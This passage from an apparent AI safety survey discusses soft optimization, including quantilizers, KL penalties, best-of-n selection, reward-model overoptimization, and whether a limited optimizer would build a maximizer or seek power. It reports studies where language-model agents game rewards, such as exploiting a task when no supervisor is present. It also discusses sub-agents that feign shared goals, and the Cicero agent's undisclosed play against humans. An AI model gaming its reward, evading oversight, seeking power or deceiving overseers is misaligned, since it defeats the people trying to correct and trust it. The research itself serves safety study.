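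Cicero's anchor policy depended on the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and pulled back its own forces. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defences in place. When England demanded that France also leave two key positions, Cicero refused because the move would have left it too exposed. Cicero's forecasts combined what people usually do after such a conversation with what the other player stood to gain, without a separate step for deciding whether a message was a lie.

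For its own move, Cicero chose the action with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln b(a).

This is the bonus for likely actions described earlier. It puts no useful limit on how much more likely an action can become. If scores run from 0 to 1, a move a thousand times less likely than another needs an expected score only 0.02 higher to be preferred.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The players weren't told they were facing a program, and nothing in their messages during the games suggested they had noticed. These games tested the whole system, including its conversation and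 message filters, so they don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

*DipLLM* (2025) reused the planning method piKL to estimate the value of moves when collecting training data for a language model that plays Diplomacy.

### A correct score with imperfect forecasts

In all these games, the developers wanted a high game score, so the proxy utility U and the true utility V were the same, and a penalty had no hidden harm to limit. The results are good evidence that staying close to human play helps an agent predict people and work with them, but they don't show whether it protects against a wrong goal.

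The programs relied on imperfect estimates of the score. A search without a penalty can favour a move because the value network overrates it or because the search mispredicts what the other players will do. Such errors could explain why a mild penalty raised scores in Diplomacy. If so, the result is a small example of soft optimization limiting the harm from a flawed estimate. Better forecasts of the other players could also explain it, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

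The developers could also choose λ by playing games and comparing the results. If the score were flawed, the same procedure would favour the λ whose play best exploited the flaw. Studying that danger requires experiments with deliberately wrong goals.

An anchor policy trained on human Diplomacy games would not guard against lying, because people lie often in the game and the score doesn't penalize it. Cicero's developers describe its messages as largely honest and credit the way its planner controlled what it wrote. They based each message on the move Cicero planned to make at the time, and they trained the model that linked messages to moves only on cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth.

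## Setting the strength and testing for specification gaming

The developers of the Diplomacy programs could set their penalty weight by playing games, because the game's score was their actual goal. Designers with a flawed proxy U can't set the strength this way, because expected U rises as q shrinks, as n grows or as β falls, so maximizing it would always select the strongest setting. To choose a weaker one, they need either an estimate of hidden cost or a second measure that is closer to V.

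### Setting the strength from an estimate of hidden cost

Suppose the trap in the thousand-plan example has a hidden cost of 1,000 instead of 100. Every plan keeps its proxy score, so the designers see no difference.

| Rule | Expected U | Expected V, hidden cost 100 | Expected V, hidden cost 1,000 | Break-even average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | – |
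| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.045 | 11.8 | 9.6 | −10.4 | 0.32 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 19.0 | 9.0 | −81.0 | 0.14 |

With the larger cost, plain imitation easily beats a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but milder selection, with q above about 0.18, still does better than imitation. The value that was best under the smaller cost, q = 0.045, now does worse than doing nothing.

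The last column follows from the limit on hidden cost. If a policy makes no action more than R times as likely as it was under b, it is sure to beat imitation whenever

average hidden cost under b < (gain in expected U) / (R − 1).

R is 1/q for a quantilizer and n for best-of-n. At q = 0.1 the gain is 5.3, and dividing it by R − 1 = 9 gives 0.59. The average hidden cost was 0.1 in the original example and is 1 here. Designers who can't estimate this cost can still decide whether they would bet that it is below 0.59, which is easier. For a KL penalty, R is exp(highest U/β)/Z, so the calculation works only if the scores have a known maximum.

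Because records can miss rare disasters, designers also need to test the system at the strength they intend to use.

### A cheap proxy and a better judge

The standard test optimizes a system against a proxy and scores the results with a better measure that the optimization does not use. For language models, the test comes from the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. Their "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO.

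Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: d × (A − B × d);
- RL: d × (A − B × ln d).

A and B are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. A describes the early gain, and B describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL. Under the RL formula, it peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. If A were 1 and B were 0.25, the best-of-n gold score would peak at a KL of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws.

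The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller B, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for the 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter language models.

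RL used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A limit of 10 nats may therefore be well past the peak for best-of-n but well short of it for RL. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting policy. Choosing β had the same effect on the gold score as choosing when to stop training. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other RL runs.

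Later experiments, such as those on gradient regularization, have found large benefits from a KL penalty. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since the penalized models may have moved less far from the reference model. Researchers would have to compare models at equal KL to find out.

### What later work changed

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The RL formula fitted these results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

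Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true score can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When the score rises and then falls, they call its peak the *hacking threshold*. Their main theorem is that for best-of-n, with any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point.

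That is too strong. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and is worth nothing otherwise. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 0.61 at n = 3, about 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. If the top millionth of responses were harmful, it would turn a third time. A single peak is a reasonable guess when true value rises and then falls with the proxy, but a designer who has found one peak can't assume the curve keeps falling after it.

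The calibration method HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. Designers can estimate the true score at many values of n by reweighting one such set with the earlier formula for how best-of-n changes each response's probability. The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches the size of the set, because it then depends on the few responses with the highest proxy scores.

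Khalaf and colleagues also offer a way to preview a KL penalty. Their *best-of-Poisson* method draws a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed under b, the method's KL divergence from b is within 0.007 nats of that of exponential reweighting with the same expected score. Designers can therefore vary μ and judge the results without training a new model for each β. The preview doesn't apply to raw scores with a few extreme values, such as the trap's score of 100.

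### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on the three tasks described earlier, Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. He gave the agents only the proxy reward and scored them on the true reward. He trained networks to imitate the top fraction of the human demonstrations and compared them with an imitator of all the demonstrations and an RL agent that maximized the proxy. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, averaged over five runs, although he mentions only values from 0.125 to 0.5 in his methods section.

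| Task | Demonstrations | Left at q = 0.01 | Quantilizers against the maximizer | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | Better | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | Better | Somewhat worse |

The maximizers all gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player relied on the bumper trick. Quantilizing avoided the worst of this gaming, but so did imitation, which is simpler. According to the abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it clearly beat imitation in only one of the three, at one setting.

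The result also did not follow the theory. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, yet a quantilizer did best in Hopper, which has none. One likely reason is that forward lean correlated with good performance among the human players, so selecting for it also selected for skill. In Video Pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. The networks apparently failed to reproduce the better play they were trained to copy, which is unsurprising with so few examples. These results are better evidence about learning from small sets of demonstrations than about the choice of q.

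### Quantilizing over states in a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues tested their state-picking agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The agent picked among the tiles with an observed reward of at least δ. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

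| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard maximizer) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax (exponential weighting of actions) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Prediction of the simple rule, any of these δ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

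The last row is calculated from the set-up. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should leave the agent the same tiles to choose from. With four goals and one corrupt tile, the agent should end on a goal four times in five and average 0.72. The results with two and four goals are close to these predictions. With one goal, the results at δ = 0.5 and 0.8 are far too low, so the program must have departed from the simple rule.

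The theory gives a recommended δ of 1 − √(1/25), or 0.8, which did worst with one goal. The recommendation assumes that at least a fifth of the tiles have a true reward of 0.8 or more, and none of the three grids had that many. Individual runs also vary widely around the averages because each run ends on one tile, and even with four goals, about one run in five should earn almost nothing.

### Correcting the score before taking the best of n

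A designer can also lower the scores of unusual responses and then select as hard as before. Yu, Wu and Block did this for best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026). They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, so its error roughly measures how far a response is from what the reward model can judge. Their method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and keeps the response with the highest result.

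Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the error network only on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the peak accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
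| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The correction removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy was fairly insensitive to the exact penalty weight. In a separate sweep, accuracy at n = 512 was 80% to 81% with a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, compared with 71.2% with no penalty. A version that predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's did much worse.

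On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was a worse guide there than a preference for familiar-looking answers, and no value of n or penalty weight can make such a proxy useful. In the paper's example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first, while the corrected score was higher for a short, correct one in the format the question asked for. Part of the gain may therefore come from formatting. A penalty on unfamiliarity also would not lower the score of a harmful response that looks ordinary.

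Khattar, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation for a November 2026 paper on how best-of-n selection can lead robots to game their scores. A program sampled up to 75 candidate movements, predicted the result of each in a simulator and carried out the one with the best predicted mix of progress and safety. The researchers added errors to that simulator and used an accurate simulator to judge each choice.

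Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the program used the accurate simulator. The average hides some sharp reversals. In one group of tasks designed to test safety around people, with a simulated arm that overreacted to commands, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. (Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly, and the drop amounts to 6 episodes out of 50.)

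A safety filter that rejected every movement the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. The program still chose unsafe movements in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75, because searching more candidates turned up more movements whose danger the simulator missed. Choosing at random with exponential weights, instead of always taking the top candidate, raised safe completion by about four percentage points under two kinds of simulator error and by about one under the third. The best degree of randomness depended on the kind of error, so designers who don't know what is wrong with their simulator can't tell how much to use.

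### Language-model agents in safety gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) turns a classic set of small safety tasks into text. Each task has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden reward but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

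Some models gamed the tasks without any training on them. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini had an average observed score of 28.1 and an average hidden score of 13.4. In Boat Race, it often stepped back and forth over a single arrow, while the thinking version of Qwen3-235B completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the observed reward with GRPO. The table gives approximate scores for the two largest.

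| Task and model | Observed, before → after | Hidden, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |

The 14B runs stopped before training had fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that training opened a gap between the two rewards. Hidden reward still rose in every row, because the untrained models could barely play. In Boat Race it then levelled off near zero, whereas completing laps would have earned 45 to 50. A designer who watched only the hidden curve would have seen steady improvement and might have missed the exploit.

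The models found the exploit at once and never tried the better strategy, so training could not reinforce it. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves didn't change this. A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. Every run used a KL penalty with the same coefficient, 0.01. That was evidently too weak to prevent the exploits, but the study doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

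A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

### A procedure for raising the strength

The experiments suggest a way to proceed when designers can afford a better measure for a sample of outputs, such as expert review or a slow but accurate simulation:

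1. Start from plain imitation and raise the strength in small steps, for example by halving q or doubling n.
2. At each step, score a fresh sample with both the proxy and the better measure.
3. Plot both scores against the strength, and plot the better measure against the proxy. Use KL only to compare runs of the same method.
4. Draw separate curves for each type of task, and plot the rate of serious failures as well as the average.
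5. Read the highest-scoring outputs, including those that the better measure also approves.
6. Choose a strength below the point where the better measure stops rising, and check it with a further measure that had no part in the choice.

The last step matters because choosing the setting that scores best on the better measure is a form of optimization, and it inflates the result, as it did in the occupancy experiments.

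Early specification gaming usually looks like success. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes training runs in which the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The outputs become wordy and confident without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model overrates. Agents may settle into short loops, as in Boat Race. A widening gap between the reward and the other evaluations is a warning even while both are rising, although random error in the proxy reward also produces some gap.

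A test at one strength can limit the possible failure rate at a stronger setting, but the limit depends on the selection rule. Moving a quantilizer from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 makes no action more than ten times as likely, and the same is true of moving from best-of-10 to best-of-100. If designers see no serious failure in 3,000 independent trials at q = 0.1, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If so, the rate is below 1% at q = 0.01 and below 10% at q = 0.001, provided that the tasks, the proxy and the base distribution stay the same. When scores are unbounded, lowering β has no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become.

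Small tests are even weaker. In the thousand-plan example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the trap once in a hundred draws on average, so 50 trials will miss it 61% of the time. If the trials miss it, the designers would measure an average true value of about 9.5, almost twice what imitation seems to offer. With a hidden cost of 1,000, the actual expected value is 0.4, and tightening q to 0.01 because of that test would lower it to −81.

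Abilities can also appear between one setting and the next. The Mixtral agent, for example, produced the silent lesson reliably only with the larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that the formulas for their curves may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models couldn't do.

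## Whether a quantilizer would build or become a maximizer

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes does little good if the agent can hand the task to another agent without the limit. Stuart Armstrong raised this objection against satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips, which a 90% chance of having made ten would meet. A maximizer in the same position would make at least as many paperclips in expectation, because it always takes the best available action. So if any plan available to the satisficer reaches the target, turning itself into a maximizer will too. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be the easiest way to reach the target.

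A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a case in which becoming a maximizer is the only way to meet the target. A contestant with the same target enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down. She knows she would accept the nine, so she expects only 8.5 on average. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for the ten and expect 9. She could also meet the target by committing to a whole strategy before the toss, but then she would already be acting like a maximizer.

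A satisficer that can't edit its own code might instead build a maximizer as a helper. The helper could keep maximizing long after the satisficer has reached its target.

### Taylor's reply

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, a quantilizer can avoid this objection. A quantilizer draws its plans from the base distribution b, so maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it may be a good way to satisfice.

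If people would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in ten thousand, even though it may well rank that plan above every other.

The designers don't have to define "maximizer" for this to work. Armstrong thought that stopping a satisficer would take "exceedingly well programmed criteria" that ruled out every variant of the trick. The 1/q limit covers all the variants together, including those nobody has thought of. A KL penalty offers much less protection against an action this rare, as in the earlier one-in-a-million disaster example.

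The reply depends on delegation being rare under b, and people often delegate to optimizers. A trader who switches on a program that searches for the most profitable orders has delegated to a maximizer, though usually a weak one. If 1% of the traders' plans include switching on such a program, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it every time. Past records may also understate the danger, because switching on a much stronger program is more harmful than switching on the programs in those records. The designers need to know how often people would delegate to the programs available now, and how much harm would follow.

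The limit also applies to each decision separately, and a single delegation may be permanent. Over 10,000 independent decisions, people who delegate in one decision out of a million have about a 1% chance of delegating at least once. For the quantilizer, the chance could be as high as 63%. The risk also compounds if the agent quantilizes each step of building a maximizer separately.

### Why a quantilizer might not stay one

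An agent is *reflectively stable* if the agents it builds, including later versions of itself, follow the same decision rule it does. Armstrong's later post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) distinguishes this from the weaker property of *reflective consistency*, which an agent lacks if it would sometimes prefer to follow a different rule. Satisficers have neither property, because they can design successors that aren't satisficers and, as in the game show, sometimes prefer to become something else themselves.

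*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) explains that an agent would want its future self to work toward the same goal, because that makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This gives a maximizer a reason to preserve its goal U. A quantilizer's restraint isn't part of U, so Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents.

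The thousand-plan example shows how quickly the restraint could disappear. Suppose an agent with q = 0.1 must choose its successor. Under b, the firm's engineers keep q at 0.1 in 90% of cases, lower it to 0.01 in 9%, and remove the limit in 1%. The agent ranks the successors by expected proxy utility.

| Successor | Expected U | Expected V | Chance under b | Chance after one replacement | Chance after two |
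|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Maximizer | 100 | 0 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The first choice obeys the 1/q limit because removing the limit becomes exactly ten times as likely as under the base distribution. But the successor usually has a smaller q, and when it chooses from the same options, the top 1% contains only the maximizer.

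If self-modification is rare under b, the 1/q limit keeps changes to the selection rule rare too, which answers part of the objection. However, the agent still has no preference for its own rule, so it has no reason to reverse a change. The protection also conflicts with some uses. A firm that wants an agent to write better trading software needs a base distribution in which people write such software, and building successors is then no longer rare.

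#### Drift without a maximizer

A successor doesn't have to be a maximizer to be worse than the original. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that can change themselves in any way at any time. The agents earn between 0 and 1 at each step and discount the future by a factor γ. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best option by up to ε in discounted value, its worst-case loss after t steps is

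the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100. An agent with an ε of 0.1 could lose all of that after about 690 steps. The possible loss grows over time because of discounting. Harm 690 steps away counts for only a thousandth as much in today's decision, so the agent may accept a change that ruins it later.

A perfect maximizer with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function doesn't deteriorate in this way. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, it never loses more than 2 out of 100, however long it runs.

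A quantilizer deliberately passes over the best action, which makes it more like the first agent. But the theorem doesn't cover it directly, because a quantilizer's choices can fall short of the best action by much more than a small ε. Tětek and colleagues also measure loss by the agent's original goal, which for a quantilizer is the proxy, and losing proxy utility isn't always bad when the proxy is flawed. Their favourable result for maximizers requires a utility function that is nearly right everywhere, and the proxy in the thousand-plan example doesn't meet this condition because it overrates the trap by 100.

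#### Giving the agent a reason to keep its limit

Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes a class of agents that do have a reason not to become maximizers of U. These agents maximize f(E(U)) for some function f, where E(U) is expected utility. If f is always increasing, the agent is an ordinary maximizer. But if U counts paperclips and f peaks at 9, a successor that expects to make 100 paperclips is a bad choice because it overshoots. Such an agent still optimizes hard to bring its expectation to exactly 9, so the design prevents one kind of extreme behaviour without making the agent mild in general.

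Kosoy's version of quantilization suggests another approach, in which the agent compares successors by the value each one guarantees. In the thousand-plan example, with an average hidden cost of 0.1, the quantilizer with q = 0.045 guarantees about 9.6, while the maximizer guarantees 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or zero. The agent would therefore choose the quantilizer. This approach works only if the agent counts everything a successor does as its own behaviour, compares that behaviour with the original b, and has a good estimate of the hidden cost.

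Even an agent that wants a successor like itself has to decide whether to trust it. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways this can go wrong in formal models. An agent becomes logically inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning. If it instead trusts its future self without any reason, it can put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. They knew of positive results only for limited decision rules, such as aiming for a threshold.

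### Seeking power for most goals

A quantilizer that never builds a maximizer may still gather resources or resist being switched off, since these help with many goals. MIRI expected quantilizers to do this less often than maximizers if the base distribution b assigns low probability to seizing control. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, but for a different kind of base distribution.

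They call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Their theorem for quantilizers has three main conditions:

- the agent chooses from a finite set of options, each of which leads to an outcome or a known lottery over outcomes;
- the base distribution gives every option the same probability;
- a larger set of options, B, contains n copies of a smaller set, A. This means that n different ways of swapping outcomes each turn A into a separate part of B, without changing the full set of options.

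The values of any utility function can be reassigned to the outcomes in different ways. For every q, the reassignments that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one.

In their Pac-Man example, the game can end in death, a cherry or an apple. The last two require Pac-Man to survive the first move, so B contains two copies of A. Three different utility values can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Applying the quantilizer's formula to each gives these counts:

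| q | Death likelier | Survival likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (same as maximizing) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last row shows that part of the tendency is already in b, so a milder q can't remove it. With no selection, the agent survives two times in three whatever its goal, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

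In the proof, if a quantilizer favours death, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes it favour survival. This relies on the base distribution being uniform, so that relabelling the outcomes leaves their probabilities unchanged. The paper proves similar results for satisficing, for best-of-n with uniform draws, and for choosing options in proportion to the exponential of their utility.

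#### When the base is human behaviour

People don't choose uniformly among the outcomes they could bring about. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off or seize control in one of a thousand ways. With a uniform base distribution, goals that favour seizing control outnumber the others by at least a thousand to one. But if the base distribution is human behaviour, and people would seize control only one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 seizes control at most one time in ten thousand, whatever its goal. The theorem's conclusion is false for this base distribution, so the theorem can't be extended to cover it.

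Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but haven't proved, that the result extends to any base under which every option in B is at least as likely as every option in A. Human behaviour could meet this condition for milder forms of power. For example, each of the traders' usual ways of keeping the firm solvent may be more likely than any particular way of bankrupting it. For most goals, a quantilizer would then tend to keep the firm solvent, much as the traders do. More worrying habits, such as hiding information from regulators, could become up to 1/q times as common if they raise profits.

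The kind of option also matters. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination, and they consider a tendency over single actions less concerning than one over final outcomes. A base that is uniform over small movements may almost never reach the outcomes that require power, because they take a long, coordinated plan. Also, "most goals" is a count over every reassignment of values, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a goal chosen by real designers would lead to power-seeking.

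### Optimizers inside a sampled plan

A quantilizer might also start a strong optimizer without choosing to delegate. The value of q limits how hard the agent selects among plans, but not what a plan does once it is running. Suppose each plan is a computer program, and one program in a thousand under b searches a billion sequences of orders for the most profitable. An agent that imitates b runs such a program in one decision out of a thousand on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 runs one in up to one decision out of a hundred. The search inside the program is then just as strong as if a maximizer had started it.

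Demski and Garrabrant see this as a risk in any search over a space rich enough to contain agents. In practice, optimization often finds something that can search for a solution instead of finding the solution directly. This searcher may have a different goal and a reason to appear to share the original one. In their example, a system that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more.

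The quantilizer's guarantee still holds if the designers have counted the harm from such programs in the average hidden cost under b. That is hard when a program behaves well until testing is over. If one program in 100,000 does $10 billion of damage, but only after deployment, it adds $100,000 to the true average cost and nothing to the cost measured in tests. At q = 0.01, the designers' estimate of the limit would be $10 million too low.

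The danger is smaller when b consists of plans that people actually carried out, because hidden programs of this kind are probably rare among them. It is greater when b is a generative model that can imitate dangerous agents. Designers can also restrict the form of the plans, for example to a list of orders too short to contain a search, although a powerful search may still have produced the list.

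## What soft optimization costs, and where the research stands

Soft optimization gives up some proxy utility to limit hidden harm, and a quantilizer that works by sampling also uses computing power on plans it discards. Researchers often measure the strength of selection in *bits*. Keeping the best half of the options is one bit, keeping the best quarter is two, and keeping the best fraction q is log₂(1/q). Drawing from b until a plan clears the threshold takes 1/q draws on average, so ten bits of selection takes about a thousand draws.

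Each additional bit doubles both the number of draws and the limit on hidden harm, but the gain in score grows much more slowly. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed under b.

| q | Bits of selection | Average draws | Gain in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.95 |

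For normally distributed rewards, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the expected reward of the best draw by only 1.6 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues show that the best of n draws is expected to beat the average by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, even when the true reward is used to pick it, so a better proxy can't raise this limit. The limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million.

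### Whether to buy a larger model instead

Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that so few bits of optimization are probably not worth the compute, and that developers would do better to train bigger models for longer. At q = 0.001, each decision takes a thousand times as much compute as a single draw, while a better model improves every draw.

This argument is about capability. A larger model is also a new base distribution, and the 1/q limit doesn't cover any difference in hidden harm between the old model and the new one. Designers would have to establish trust again for the new model.

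One commenter suggests training a student model on the selected outputs to avoid drawing many samples for each decision. For example, developers could draw 10 million plans to collect 10,000 from the top thousandth, train the student to imitate them, and then make one draw per decision. The commenter proposes this for the case where safety is already solved, and a student that copies imperfectly may produce plans that b never would.

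Another commenter points out that the problem is much easier when the training data include rewards, as records of people playing the video game Breakout do. Developers can then ask the model for play in the top 5% of observed rewards, instead of drawing samples and discarding the low-scoring ones. Most text on the internet, however, doesn't include rewards.

The cost also matters less for tasks slightly beyond ordinary human performance. A plan from the top tenth takes ten draws.

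For language models, however, the prompt may use up bits before any selection by score. Carey notes that a prompted model of human text acts as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would have written the prompt. If that chance is one in a billion, the prompt alone uses about 30 bits, and the guarantee allows up to a billion times as much harm as human writing in general. Designers can instead take the model's replies to that prompt as b, but then they need evidence about those replies.

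### A maximizer with a short output

Some critics see a quantilizer as a maximizer that can output only a few bits. Suppose b is uniform over long bit strings, each encoding a strategy. If a strategy takes n bits to describe and the rest of the string has no effect, about one random string in 2ⁿ encodes it. A quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

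The comparison also works in the other direction, because a maximizer can specify a strategy by its position in a fixed pseudo-random list. A list a few times 2ⁿ entries long almost certainly contains at least one strategy in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and writing down its position takes only slightly more than n bits. On this view, quantilizing is no better than limiting how many bits an AI can output, which few safety researchers consider enough.

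The equivalence is roughly right, but its importance depends on the base distribution b. If b consists of random motor commands, nearly all of them would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor. Only a tiny q would then produce any coffee, and a q that small permits almost anything. If b instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 could succeed every time with two bits of selection. A maximizer with the same two bits can only choose among about four things a person might have done.

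The two designs may still work differently inside. A powerful search that can output only two bits might find a way to affect the world through its hardware, while a simple sampler wouldn't search for one.

A railway example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much a quantilizer's results depend on its base distribution. An agent controls two switches, and one of the four settings causes a crash. The true values of the settings are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. The proxy gives the crash a score of 1 and matches the true values of the other three. A maximizer always causes the crash. With a uniform base and q = 0.5, a quantilizer would cause it half the time, for an average true value of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 from picking at random. If the base were signallers who cause a crash once in a million decisions,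 the same quantilizer would cause one at most twice in a million.

### Targeted impact

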